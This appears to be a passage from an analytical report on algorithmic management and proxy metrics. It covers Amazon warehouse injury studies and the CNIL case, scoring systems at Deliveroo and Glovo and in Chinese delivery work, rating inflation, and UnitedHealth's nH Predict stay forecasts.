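The timing of the 2020 changes makes Nichols's objection hard to answer. Amazon stopped monitoring rates, relaxed its leave rules and paused write-ups within a few weeks, while demand was surging and warehouses were introducing social distancing. Soteria's 42 variables could adjust for some of these overlapping changes, but a comparison with warehouses that had kept the old rules would have been much more convincing. The team appears to have asked to test more flexible time off at a limited number of sites, and a later document suggests that Amazon's leaders refused.

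Amazon calls Soteria inaccurate and outdated. It reports that between 2019 and 2023, its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% and its rate of injuries requiring at least a day off work fell by 75%. Deliveries also became faster in those years, and Amazon argues that injuries would have risen if speed caused them. But faster delivery doesn't require anyone to pack faster, and Amazon itself attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting out steps. The trend therefore shows that delivery can get faster while injuries fall, but it doesn't measure the effect of handling more items per hour.

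The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the warehouses are. The committee's staff calculate that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the past seven years its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in other companies' warehouses. The second gap is wider because the industry average includes Amazon, which is large enough to raise it.

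Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with others of more than 1,000 employees, because its own buildings in that comparison average 1,400 employees. For its courier and delivery operations, it reports 6.3 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, compared with an industry average of 9.7. Neither side's figures go beyond 2023.

The recordable rate is also a proxy. An injury counts only if it needs more than first aid, and the committee alleges that warehouse first-aid staff delay sending people to doctors, which would keep the count down. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its records found only small clerical errors.

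Washington state's labour department issued four citations to Amazon in 2021 and 2022 over unsafe working conditions. After a hearing with six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria, a judge dismissed them in July 2024 because the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon won again on appeal, and in late 2024 the state was planning a further appeal. The judge's ruling counts against the committee's conclusions, because witnesses from both sides gave evidence, but it does not establish that the pace is safe.

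### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, Project Elderwand, another internal study, examined how many times a picker can repeat the same movement before the strain on the lower back becomes excessive. It put the upper limit for robotic warehouses at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks. Pickers were averaging 2,398 per shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

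The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The average number of picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. The same document also contains an estimate that each additional 100 items per shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would mean the limit reduces risk by only 3% or 4%. The documents therefore provide stronger evidence that the limit would reduce risk than they do for the size of the reduction.

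To enforce the limit, the team wanted to adapt a program called Mind & Body Moments, which shows workers an hourly 30-second prompt to stretch or breathe. According to an internal document, the prompts had not reduced musculoskeletal injuries. If someone was working too fast for the limit, the new version would stop assigning them tasks until they took a break. The team planned a first trial to check for disruption to operations, and wrote that it would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

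Amazon says the pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective. An Amazon witness in the Washington case said more specifically that the software could not enforce the limit for technical reasons. A trial in which the limit never took effect can't show whether it would protect workers' backs. Amazon could also have lowered the expected rates, but all the robotic-warehouse pickers interviewed by the Senate HELP Committee's staff had targets above 216 items an hour.

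Amazon chose instead to reduce the strain of each movement. Its software now directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which the company says has reduced cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. It has also installed adjustable workstations at some sites. These changes could help at any pace, though Amazon's figures measure force, not injuries.

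### What managers still decide

Human managers still have considerable discretion over what the scanners record. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on research with Amazon warehouse workers. Cheon followed three online communities between 2020 and 2022 and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. None of them was a manager, and people who discuss their work online may be unusually interested in how the system operates, so their accounts are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

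The system closely tracks receiving, stowing, picking and packing. It doesn't track tasks like restocking a workstation or carrying empty containers as closely, so workers or managers have to enter that time by hand. One interviewee who trained new colleagues said the computer would show her doing nothing unless she entered a code.

When the scans stop for several minutes, a manager may come and ask why. One worker called the explanation "bridging dead time". Unless the manager accepts it, the worker may get a warning. Another worker's record showed an hour-long break she hadn't taken. She said she was lucky to get on well with her managers, and that the same error could cause trouble for other people. Cheon and Erickson call managers "context probers" because they check whether something unusual explains a bad number, and conclude that workers depend heavily on how strictly each manager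 does this.

An Amazon record shows that in December 2023, software measured 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning for an employee at a million-square-foot warehouse. The employee explained that it came from several trips to the toilet. The manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, and issued a first written warning for the other 34.

Unlike a supervisor who watches the work, a manager exercising this discretion starts with a number that the worker has to account for. The Senate HELP Committee's staff found two cases in which more than ten days passed between the idle time and the conversation about it. One worker kept a timer on a watch as a precaution, and another carried a notebook.

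Managers are supposed to correct the data, but they can also edit it for their own benefit. They have a target for the volume of goods handled per hour of labour, and one worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers "hide hours" in the system to make that figure look better.

Workers game the measures in several ways:

- A picker takes small items such as chocolate bars first, which builds up a high rate before the slow work of picking popcorn machines.
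- A picker with an unfavourable route logs out for five minutes, so that the system gives the route to somebody else.
- A picker prints the barcodes for an item and its shelf and scans them without walking to the shelf.
- A stower with ten identical books scans one book and the shelf ten times in a row, and then shelves the whole pile at once.

Picking the chocolate first changes the order of the work and may harm nobody, while avoiding a bad route raises one person's rate by leaving that route to a colleague. The books cause no problem if the stower has counted them correctly. If the count is wrong, Amazon's records will be wrong too, and a later picker may look for a book that isn't there.

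### France and the scan that is too fast

Amazon's French warehouses have used an indicator called the "Stow Machine Gun", which flags an item if a worker scans it less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because such fast scanning makes mistakes more likely. It is a guardrail metric against excessive speed, but scanning every 1.25 seconds would mean 2,880 items an hour, about eight times the highest stowing rate that American workers reported. The indicator can detect implausibly fast scanning, but a worker could keep up an exhausting pace without triggering it.

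This was one of three indicators that led the French data protection authority, the CNIL, to fine Amazon's French logistics company €32 million in December 2023. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the other two were "idle time", recorded when a scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more, and "latency", recorded when it was inactive for between one and ten minutes.

Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* gives Amazon's reasons for the two inactivity measures. (The GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.) Amazon said that idle time usually meant a technical fault, an employee who needed help or an unauthorised break. It said it recorded latency around breaks and at the start and end of shifts because supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations.

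The CNIL accepted that the demands of Amazon's business could justify using scanners to manage the work. It objected to measuring interruptions so precisely that employees might have to justify any pause, and considered that the system put them under continuous pressure. It also objected to Amazon keeping every worker's detailed data and statistics for 31 days. It reasoned that supervisors could use live data to help someone or move them to another task, and that weekly totals would be enough for training and appraisal. Amazon called the conclusions "factually incorrect", according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and appealed.

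On 23 December 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted all three indicators and cut the fine to €15 million.

PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasons. The court found that the Stow Machine Gun exists to identify handling and storage errors and does not impose a working speed. It considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because it responds only to more than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity and does not govern legally guaranteed breaks. The latency indicator covers only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks.

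The CNIL gave most weight to the continuous recording, which makes workers aware that they might have to explain any pause, while the court gave most weight to the narrow conditions under which each indicator produces a signal. The court's decision concerned data protection law, so it did not settle whether Amazon's expected rates are safe or fair.

The court did agree with the CNIL about the 31-day retention period. PPC Land reports that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator that long for planning, training or appraisal, and that the court called the breach serious negligence. The reduced fine also covered failings that Amazon did not contest, including poor security for its video surveillance software and not properly telling temporary workers how it used their data. A shorter retention period would still allow live monitoring, but supervisors could not look as far back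 for pauses that a worker may no longer be able to explain.

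## Ride-hailing and delivery apps: star ratings and reliability scores

Many drivers and couriers who find work through an app have no manager to talk to, whereas an Amazon warehouse worker can at least explain a half-hour gap in scans to one. The company behind the app, usually called a platform, treats most of its drivers and couriers as self-employed. Its software offers them jobs and scores their work, and a low score may mean less work the following week.

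*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) lists the measures Indian platforms use to assess workers: customer ratings, complaints, the share of offered orders a worker accepts, travel efficiency, and how consistently the worker logs in and out. Each is a proxy that also reflects things other than the worker's performance. For example, a customer may give one star because the restaurant forgot the drinks, or a driver may turn down a job because the road is flooded. Drivers told Kumar and Narayanan that they got no leeway for known traffic hotspots, and that a platform could record a late start after a five-minute delay.

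Platforms use star ratings and reliability scores to decide who gets the next order and who can book the busiest shifts. A bad enough record can also lead to *deactivation*, the closing of a worker's account, which has much the same effect as dismissal.

The rules vary by country. Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders or reduce their work for turning down a job (Purificato, 2021, *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo’s algorithm*). The systems Deliveroo and Glovo ran in Italy relied mainly on attendance, volume of work and customer ratings instead. Both are unusually well documented because of court and regulatory proceedings.

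### Deliveroo and the Bologna ruling

Until 2 November 2020, the food-delivery company Deliveroo let its Italian riders book sessions for the following week. How early a rider could book depended on two figures, which a labour judge describes in Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), an order signed on 31 December 2020:

- *Reliability* fell when a rider missed a booked session. To attend, the rider had to log in within the first 15 minutes, from inside the delivery zone.
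- *Peak participation* reflected how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food.

Deliveroo calculated both figures over the rider's last 14 working days. Every Monday, the 15% of riders with the best figures could start booking shifts at 11 a.m. The next 25% could book from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m. Out of 1,000 riders, 600 would have had to choose from the shifts the first 400 had left.

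Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He estimated that he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third, and sometimes none. One July, he cancelled some weekend sessions at short notice. His reliability fell from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second group to the third. These are one man's estimates, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had more choice.

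The ruling concerns Deliveroo's booking system, though commentators often call this the "Frank" case, after the company's algorithm. Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders to riders and had nothing to do with the booking scores.

Three local unions argued that the system penalised strikers, because missing a booked session to strike lowered a rider's reliability score. Deliveroo replied that riders could log in and then refuse every order. But the app checked their location, so riders who were on strike or sick would still have had to travel to their work area to protect their scores.

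Cancelling beforehand did not solve the problem either, because, as the judge pointed out, it would give Deliveroo time to find replacements and so defeat the purpose of a strike. Deliveroo also denied that late cancellation affected a rider's figures, but it warned on its own website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower them. The company never gave the court the exact formula.

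The judge found *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects people's beliefs, and the courts count union activity as an expression of belief. The booking system treated a rider who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child the same as one who missed a session for a trivial reason. Deliveroo argued that this was appropriate because the riders were self-employed and their reasons did not concern the company. The judge held that the system was discriminatory because it ignored those reasons.

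If an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the app crashed, Deliveroo staff could use a program that simulated attendance and restored the rider's figures. This damaged the company's defence because it showed that Deliveroo could correct the figures and had chosen not to do so for illness or strikes. The judge objected that riders had no way to justify an absence that the law protects, but did not object to scoring attendance or encouraging riders to cancel early.

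Deliveroo also argued that booking was optional because riders could log in without a reservation whenever a session had space. The judge answered that this option did not make the booking system lawful, and that bookings could fill most of the available sessions. She ordered the company to publish the ruling and pay the unions €50,000. The booking system needed no further change because Deliveroo had already abolished the staggered booking times.

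*Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* (Lomas, 2021) reports that the Italian union confederation CGIL called the decision "an epochal turning point". Deliveroo disagreed with the decision and said that no case of discrimination had been proven at the trial. The unions did not have to identify individual victims, because under Italian law a rule that *could* put a group at a disadvantage is enough. The order is therefore good evidence of how the scoring worked, but it contains no count of the riders who lost hours because they were ill or on strike.

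### Foodinho and the excellence score

Foodinho runs the Italian business of Glovo, a Spanish delivery company. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check that its algorithms for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) describes this as the authority's first decision about riders.

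A second investigation led to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), which gives the formula for Glovo's "excellence score" as Foodinho explained it to inspectors. The score covered a rider's last 28 days of using the app, which did not have to be consecutive, and recent days counted for more. The weights varied by city. In Florence they were:

| Component | What it measured | Weight |
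| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer rating | Thumbs up or down from customers | 33% |
| High-demand slots | Share of the six busiest hours worked, generally Saturday and Sunday dinner | 17% |
| No-shows | Booked slots for which the rider did not check in | 5% |

Each component ran from 0 to 5. Leaving aside the extra weight for recent days, a rider in Florence with 3 for contribution, 2.5 for customer rating, 5 for no-shows and 0 for high-demand slots would score:

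(0.45 × 3) + (0.33 × 2.5) + (0.05 × 5) + (0.17 × 0) = 2.43

Working every weekend dinner would add 0.85 points. A single parent without a weekend babysitter could not earn those points, however good their deliveries were on other days.

Foodinho was more lenient than Deliveroo about absences. Riders could cancel without penalty until one minute before a slot began, and no-shows counted for only 5% of the score in Florence. But Foodinho also rescaled each component of the score against the city's other riders. If the lowest figure in the city was 4 and the highest was 5, the software stretched that range to run from 0 to 5, so a rider with 4.5 received 2.5 and a rider with 4 received 0. As with Amazon's slowest 5%, somebody always came last, and the rescaling could turn small differences due to luck into large ones.

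Riders booked slots on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and those with high scores had priority. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), the authority found that this kept riders with lower scores out of slots, particularly in Rome and Milan, where slots often ran out. A rider who disagreed with a thumbs down could not see which customer or order it came from, and could make only a general objection.

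The inspectors also asked how riders lost their accounts. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and recorded 53,861 as blocked. Only about 36,500 riders were active that year, so the blocked figure probably includes repeated blocks or accounts that were never used. Foodinho also blocked accounts for expired documents, missed training or holding too much of customers' cash, so the figure doesn't show how many people were punished for low scores.

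The software listed "bad rating" and "many reassignments" among the possible reasons for a block. Foodinho told Garante Privacy that it did not use either in Italy and had asked Glovo to switch them off. According to QuotidianoPiù, however, the authority considered order reassignment one of the causes of disconnection.

When Foodinho suspected fraud or another breach, it suspended the account and emailed the rider, who had six days to reply. Staff read any reply and decided whether to reopen the account, but riders who missed the email lost their accounts.

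The case that prompted the investigation was an exception to this procedure. Sebastian Galassi died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022, while making a delivery for Foodinho. An employee closed his account by hand, which the company said was to stop anyone else from using it. The menu of reasons had no entry for a death, so the account's status read "other". The system then sent Galassi a standard deactivation message. Foodinho called this an error and said it had no suitable message for such a situation.

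The authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the standard messages did not tell riders they could contest a deactivation or ask to have their account restored. The app also tracked riders' locations while they were off duty, according to Centro Diritti Umani, a human rights centre at the University of Padua. Foodinho said it would not contest the measures and would pay a reduced fine, and it got another 90 days to comply.

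A more recent dispute concerns how Glovo measures working time. In February 2026 an Italian court placed the company under judicial supervision over low pay. Glovo then offered riders €14 an hour instead of €10, and at least €3 a delivery instead of €2.50. *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports that Milan's prosecutors objected to letting an algorithm decide how much time counted. They estimated that it would leave out an average of three hours in every ten. If so, riders would earn €98 for ten hours of work at the new hourly rate, compared with €100 for ten fully paid hours at the old one. *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (Il Post, 2026) reports that the prosecutors asked the judge to reject the plan.

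A count of deliveries leaves out the time riders spend waiting outside restaurants. In September 2026 a Turin court ruled that Glovo had to pay a dismissed rider for this waiting time. Sky TG24's *Glovo, i rider vanno pagati anche durante attesa* (2026) reports that the judge recognised the rider as a permanent full-time employee, and QuiFinanza's *Glovo, una sentenza stabilisce che l'attesa va retribuita* (2026) adds that Glovo must reinstate the rider. Italy's decree implementing the EU Platform Work Directive came into force that December, according to L'Italiano's *Rider, stop ai licenziamenti decisi dagli algoritmi* (2026).

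### Rating inflation

Another weakness of customer ratings is that people become more generous when they know a low score could hurt someone. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) studied this in *Reputation Inflation*, using records from a large online marketplace where employers hire and then rate freelancers. The average public rating there rose from under four stars out of five in 2007 to more than four and a half in 2016.

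Better work could also have caused the rise, since weak freelancers may leave and the others gain experience. The researchers therefore compared the stars with two other measures of employer satisfaction, private feedback and written reviews. The private feedback, which freelancers could not see, did not improve in step with the public ratings. For the written reviews, the researchers trained a model to predict the stars from the words in early reviews, then applied it to later ones. The wording had become more positive, but by much less than the stars had risen. Employers who wrote lukewarm reviews were giving more stars than employers who wrote similar reviews years before.

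The marketplace later began to show employers a summary of the private feedback on freelancers, and those scores started to rise too. This fits the explanation that employers inflate a rating when it has consequences for the freelancer. The study covers freelance projects, so it does not measure how fast ratings inflate for taxi rides or takeaways, but the same motive exists there. A passenger who thinks four stars could get a driver's account closed may well give five for an ordinary trip.

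Inflated ratings lose information, as 2.1 degrees did in Strathern's example, and they give the remaining low scores more influence. Suppose 95 of a driver's last 100 passengers gave five stars and five gave one star, for an average of 4.8. If five more had given one star instead of five, the average would be 4.6. On a platform that removed drivers below 4.7, those five ratings would be enough to end the driver's work, and the other 90 passengers could not offset them because they had already given the highest score.

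### Income, stress and wrongful deactivation

Human Rights Watch examined seven American platforms in *The Gig Trap* (2025). It interviewed 95 workers and surveyed 127 in Texas. The survey respondents' median pay, including tips and after expenses, was $5.12 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Nearly a third had lost an account, and platforms later cleared almost half of these workers of wrongdoing.

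A survey of 127 people in one state cannot establish a national error rate, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Fares, fuel and unpaid waiting also affect pay, so the low pay doesn't measure the effect of ratings. The cleared cases are more direct evidence of error, because the platforms reversed those decisions. A reversal may still come too late for a worker who has already missed two weeks' rent.

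Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 workers in the Delhi area and Bengaluru, along with 21 executives, worker advocates and other stakeholders. One of the two researchers had previously worked for an Indian platform. One driver said drivers are deactivated when a customer complains about an accident, even if someone else caused the accident. Another interviewee reported that platforms had closed accounts without explanation, in some cases after workers had complained or joined protests. These accounts show what kinds of mistakes and abuses to look for, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

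The platforms' automatic checks made mistakes. Some apps ask for a selfie to confirm that the right person is working and wearing the uniform. One worker told the researchers that he was penalised for not wearing the company T-shirt although he had it on in the photograph. Another said that a friend sometimes worked on his account without the check detecting it.

Workers found chat support useful for urgent problems, such as cancelling an order, but much less useful for penalties and closed accounts. One described a chatbot that did not understand what he was telling it. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies publish, in plain language, which data their algorithms use and how much each item counts. It also recommends that a person always be able to review the algorithms' decisions. Publication might not be enough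 for everyone, since one of the Indian workers thought he and his colleagues would not understand the "maths" even if a company explained it.

Strict control may not be the main source of difficulty. In *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 Indian workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. They examined whether supportive practices, such as training and fair pay, were linked to better performance through a feeling of mutual loyalty between worker and platform. The estimated link was weakest, at 0.041, among workers who reported a middling level of algorithmic control, compared with 0.088 among those who reported the least and 0.092 among those who reported the most. The corresponding link with well-being was positive and about the same at every level of control.

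The researchers' explanation is that moderate control is often confusing, while strict control can come with clear rules. But their questionnaire measured how strict the control was, not how clear. Workers also rated their own performance, and all the answers came from a single survey, so people who were already doing well may have felt better treated. The result is a reason to test clear rules and appeals, but it isn't evidence that stricter scoring makes workers better off.

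### Delivery-time limits in China

Couriers who deliver late can lose money or a good score, and they can often avoid being late by riding dangerously. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* drew national attention to the problem in *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020). It reported that the time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Couriers described jumping red lights and riding against the traffic to keep up.

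The article also described how couriers' speed could lead the app to tighten its time limits. Suppose that a safe trip takes 35 minutes and the app allows 32. Couriers who ride the wrong way down a one-way street arrive in 30. The software records the 30 minutes but not the one-way street, so its next estimate for the route is shorter. Couriers then have to break the rules just to be on time. This is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure.

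*Renwu* cited Shanghai traffic police figures that amounted to an average of one courier killed or injured every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. These figures show that the work was dangerous, but not how much the time limits contributed, because the number of couriers was growing quickly and any long day on a scooter carries some risk. A stronger test would compare accidents among similar couriers before and after a change in the limits.

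Customers add to the pressure on couriers. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers in China about the map and countdown that customers see while they wait. Many customers thought a courier was being lazy when the dot on the map stopped moving, although the courier might be waiting for the food or have no signal. They treated the estimated arrival time as a promise, and one said that couriers who missed it should be penalized for "breach of contract".

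Couriers changed how they worked as a result. One avoided shortcuts through places with no signal, where he would disappear from the customer's map. Another sometimes delivered a more distant order first because its tracking data looked more likely to cause a complaint. The map, which is meant to show customers how their delivery is going, made some deliveries slower.

Some suspicions were justified. One courier admitted that some colleagues took on too many orders and made long detours, though he thought most odd routes had innocent causes. Some couriers paid no attention to how their movements looked. The researchers recruited all the interviewees through social media and did not measure journeys, so the interviews show why a courier might take a slower route but not how much time this adds overall.

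After the *Renwu* article, the Chinese platform Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, and its larger rival Meituan promised couriers eight minutes of flexibility. Meituan later committed to replacing fines for lateness with a points system by the end of 2025. Under that system, a single late order would not immediately reduce a courier's income, but couriers would still have a reason to hurry if the points affect bonuses or future work. The effect on safety therefore depends on what the points are worth and how much time the app allows. The change also doesn't remove complaints, which Meng and colleagues note can lead to financial penalties too.

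### The case for ratings

Platforms could not easily replace these measures with supervisors, because a supervisor cannot be present at every ride or delivery, whereas the customer already is. Meituan and its competitors handled more than 150 million orders a day in China in July 2025, according to Meng and colleagues. Ratings can reveal a driver who frightens passengers, and location data can help establish what happened on a disputed trip.

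There is some independent evidence that this kind of management can work. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) uses movement data such as speed and braking to compare UberX and UberTaxi drivers. UberX drivers use private cars, and Uber relies heavily on ratings and incentives to manage them. UberTaxi drivers are licensed taxi drivers who also accept trips through the app. The UberX drivers drove better on comparable trips, and drivers improved after Uber notified them that their ratings had fallen below a threshold.

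This is better evidence than a rise in average stars would be, because the researchers measured the driving itself. The two groups may differ in other ways, so ratings may not explain the whole gap. The improvement after a notification is stronger evidence than the gap. The notification warned drivers and gave them a chance to change, which is a much milder use of a score than closing an account.

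Workers can also benefit from software. Kumar and Narayanan met an electrician who had gone door to door with his visiting card and found no work. After joining a platform, he could support his family and pay off his debts. New workers can sign up in hours without losing a day's wages to an interview, and some platforms log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. People who want to choose their own hours may also prefer an app to a manager who sets their shifts. For many of the workers interviewed, though, gig work was one of few options, so their staying does not show that they liked the scoring. When they had a dispute over pay or a penalty, they wanted to speak to a person and get an answer by a fixed date.

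## Health care: predicted stays and past spending in place of clinical judgement

Riders and drivers often struggle to find anyone who will hear their side of a dispute. But UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, employs nurses, therapists and physicians to judge whether elderly patients still need a nursing home. The argument over its software is about whether those staff were free to disagree with its forecast of how long a patient would stay.

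UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, adjusted for the member's health, so the insurer earns more when members use less care. Much of the potential saving is in *post-acute care*, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. In 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 on average, while 30 days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

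Nursing homes, unlike insurers, have an incentive to prolong stays, and for decades some kept patients longer than necessary. Many patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. A shorter stay can be better for the patient as well as cheaper for the insurer, if somebody has correctly judged that the patient is ready to leave.

### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

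UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers, in May 2020. To use naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, a care coordinator (usually a nurse or therapist) enters details about the patient, including the main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation. The coordinator also answers questions about daily life, such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The tool finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and uses their records to estimate how much therapy the patient will need, how far the patient will recover and how long the stay will last.

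Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in a 2023 series, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They describe a case manager entering the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. Within minutes, the software predicted a stay of 17 days.

The forecast is based on an average, so it can be wrong for individual patients even when it is right for the group. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 10 days of care and the other half need 24. The average is 17, and an insurer that stops paying on day 17 leaves the sicker half without coverage for the last week they need. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this regressional failure.

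The length of past stays also depends on more than illness. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable". It varies with family support, the layout of a patient's home and the ability to pay. A patient who left early because the money ran out would appear in the database as having needed only a short stay. NaviHealth says that its data include patients' location and "social vulnerability", but it has not disclosed exactly where the records come from. At the time of STAT's report, the company had published no study of the forecasts' accuracy.

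### From forecast to target

Several former employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand a patient's condition and plan for discharge. They said the trouble began after the takeover, when managers started treating the forecast as a target discharge date. Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days forecast, and that in 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%.

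NaviHealth calculated the margin across a group of patients. If the forecasts for ten patients came to 100 days, the ten could stay no more than 101 days in total. One patient could stay longer than forecast, but if that patient caught pneumonia and needed eight extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of seven days early.

The 2023 target also included "short stays", in which a patient soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home. STAT does not give the full formula. If naviHealth simply added up the days, a patient who returned to hospital on day 3 of a 17-day forecast would have put the case manager 14 days under the forecast.

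A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed the target, and that nobody would apply it to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care".

The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of how strictly managers enforced it is weaker because it comes mainly from three former case managers. Amber Lynch, the only one named, said naviHealth dismissed her for missing goals that included length of stay, but she had also missed paperwork deadlines. One company presentation showed that case managers met the target early in 2023 but exceeded it by the summer, so the pressure did not always work. The presentation also tracked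 how many patients each case manager handled and how many they spoke to face to face, but STAT mentions no measure in it of how patients fared after they left.

### Whether the tool decides coverage

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest reply in a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. The roughly 2,000 care coordinators at naviHealth can approve care but cannot deny it. When a coordinator is unsure whether Medicare's rules cover a patient, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. Only they can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

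According to the same filing, the forecast can also matter less directly, because coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay. The company says that coordinators ultimately set the schedule. If the forecast is 17 days, the question of stopping payment is likely to come up around day 17, whereas a 25-day forecast might have given the same patient another week. A coordinator with a margin to meet also has a reason to send a doubtful case to a physician instead of approving more days.

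According to STAT, naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the predicted date. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that physicians were ending coverage for people the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

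KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and their advocates in several states noticed that coverage often ended on the predicted day. This is weak evidence that the prediction replaced clinical judgement, because an accurate forecast would also match the day patients were ready to leave. Cases where the patient plainly was not ready are stronger evidence.

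Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted that she would spend 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted end of her stay, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She stayed for almost three months, and the bill came to nearly $40,000. A judge later ruled that the insurer should pay it. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss her care, citing privacy law.

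### The Senate's figures on denials

The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained figures that insurers do not normally publish. Its majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They looked at *prior authorisation*, the approval that an insurer requires before it will pay for care. UnitedHealthcare's initial denials changed as follows:

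| Type of request | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The overall rate hardly changed because post-acute care makes up a small part of all requests. The published total therefore did not show the ninefold rise for nursing facilities.

These figures mostly concern whether patients can enter a facility, while naviHealth's 1% target concerned how long they stayed. The figures therefore do not measure the effect of the target or show how much nH Predict contributed to the refusals. 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare, but the insurer was also introducing other automation. In early tests, one such model increased the denial rate because, according to the minutes of an internal committee, reviewers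 were finding evidence they had previously missed. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable over the same years, so the rise was not industry-wide.

Staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found a 2022 presentation in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. In its 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests that some did before then.

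A higher denial rate doesn't show that patients were harmed. Some studies cited by the subcommittee's staff found that Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. Most such comparisons use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so they can't show whether the later denials were safe.

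### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company breached its insurance agreements by using nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care, and they want to represent everyone it treated this way.

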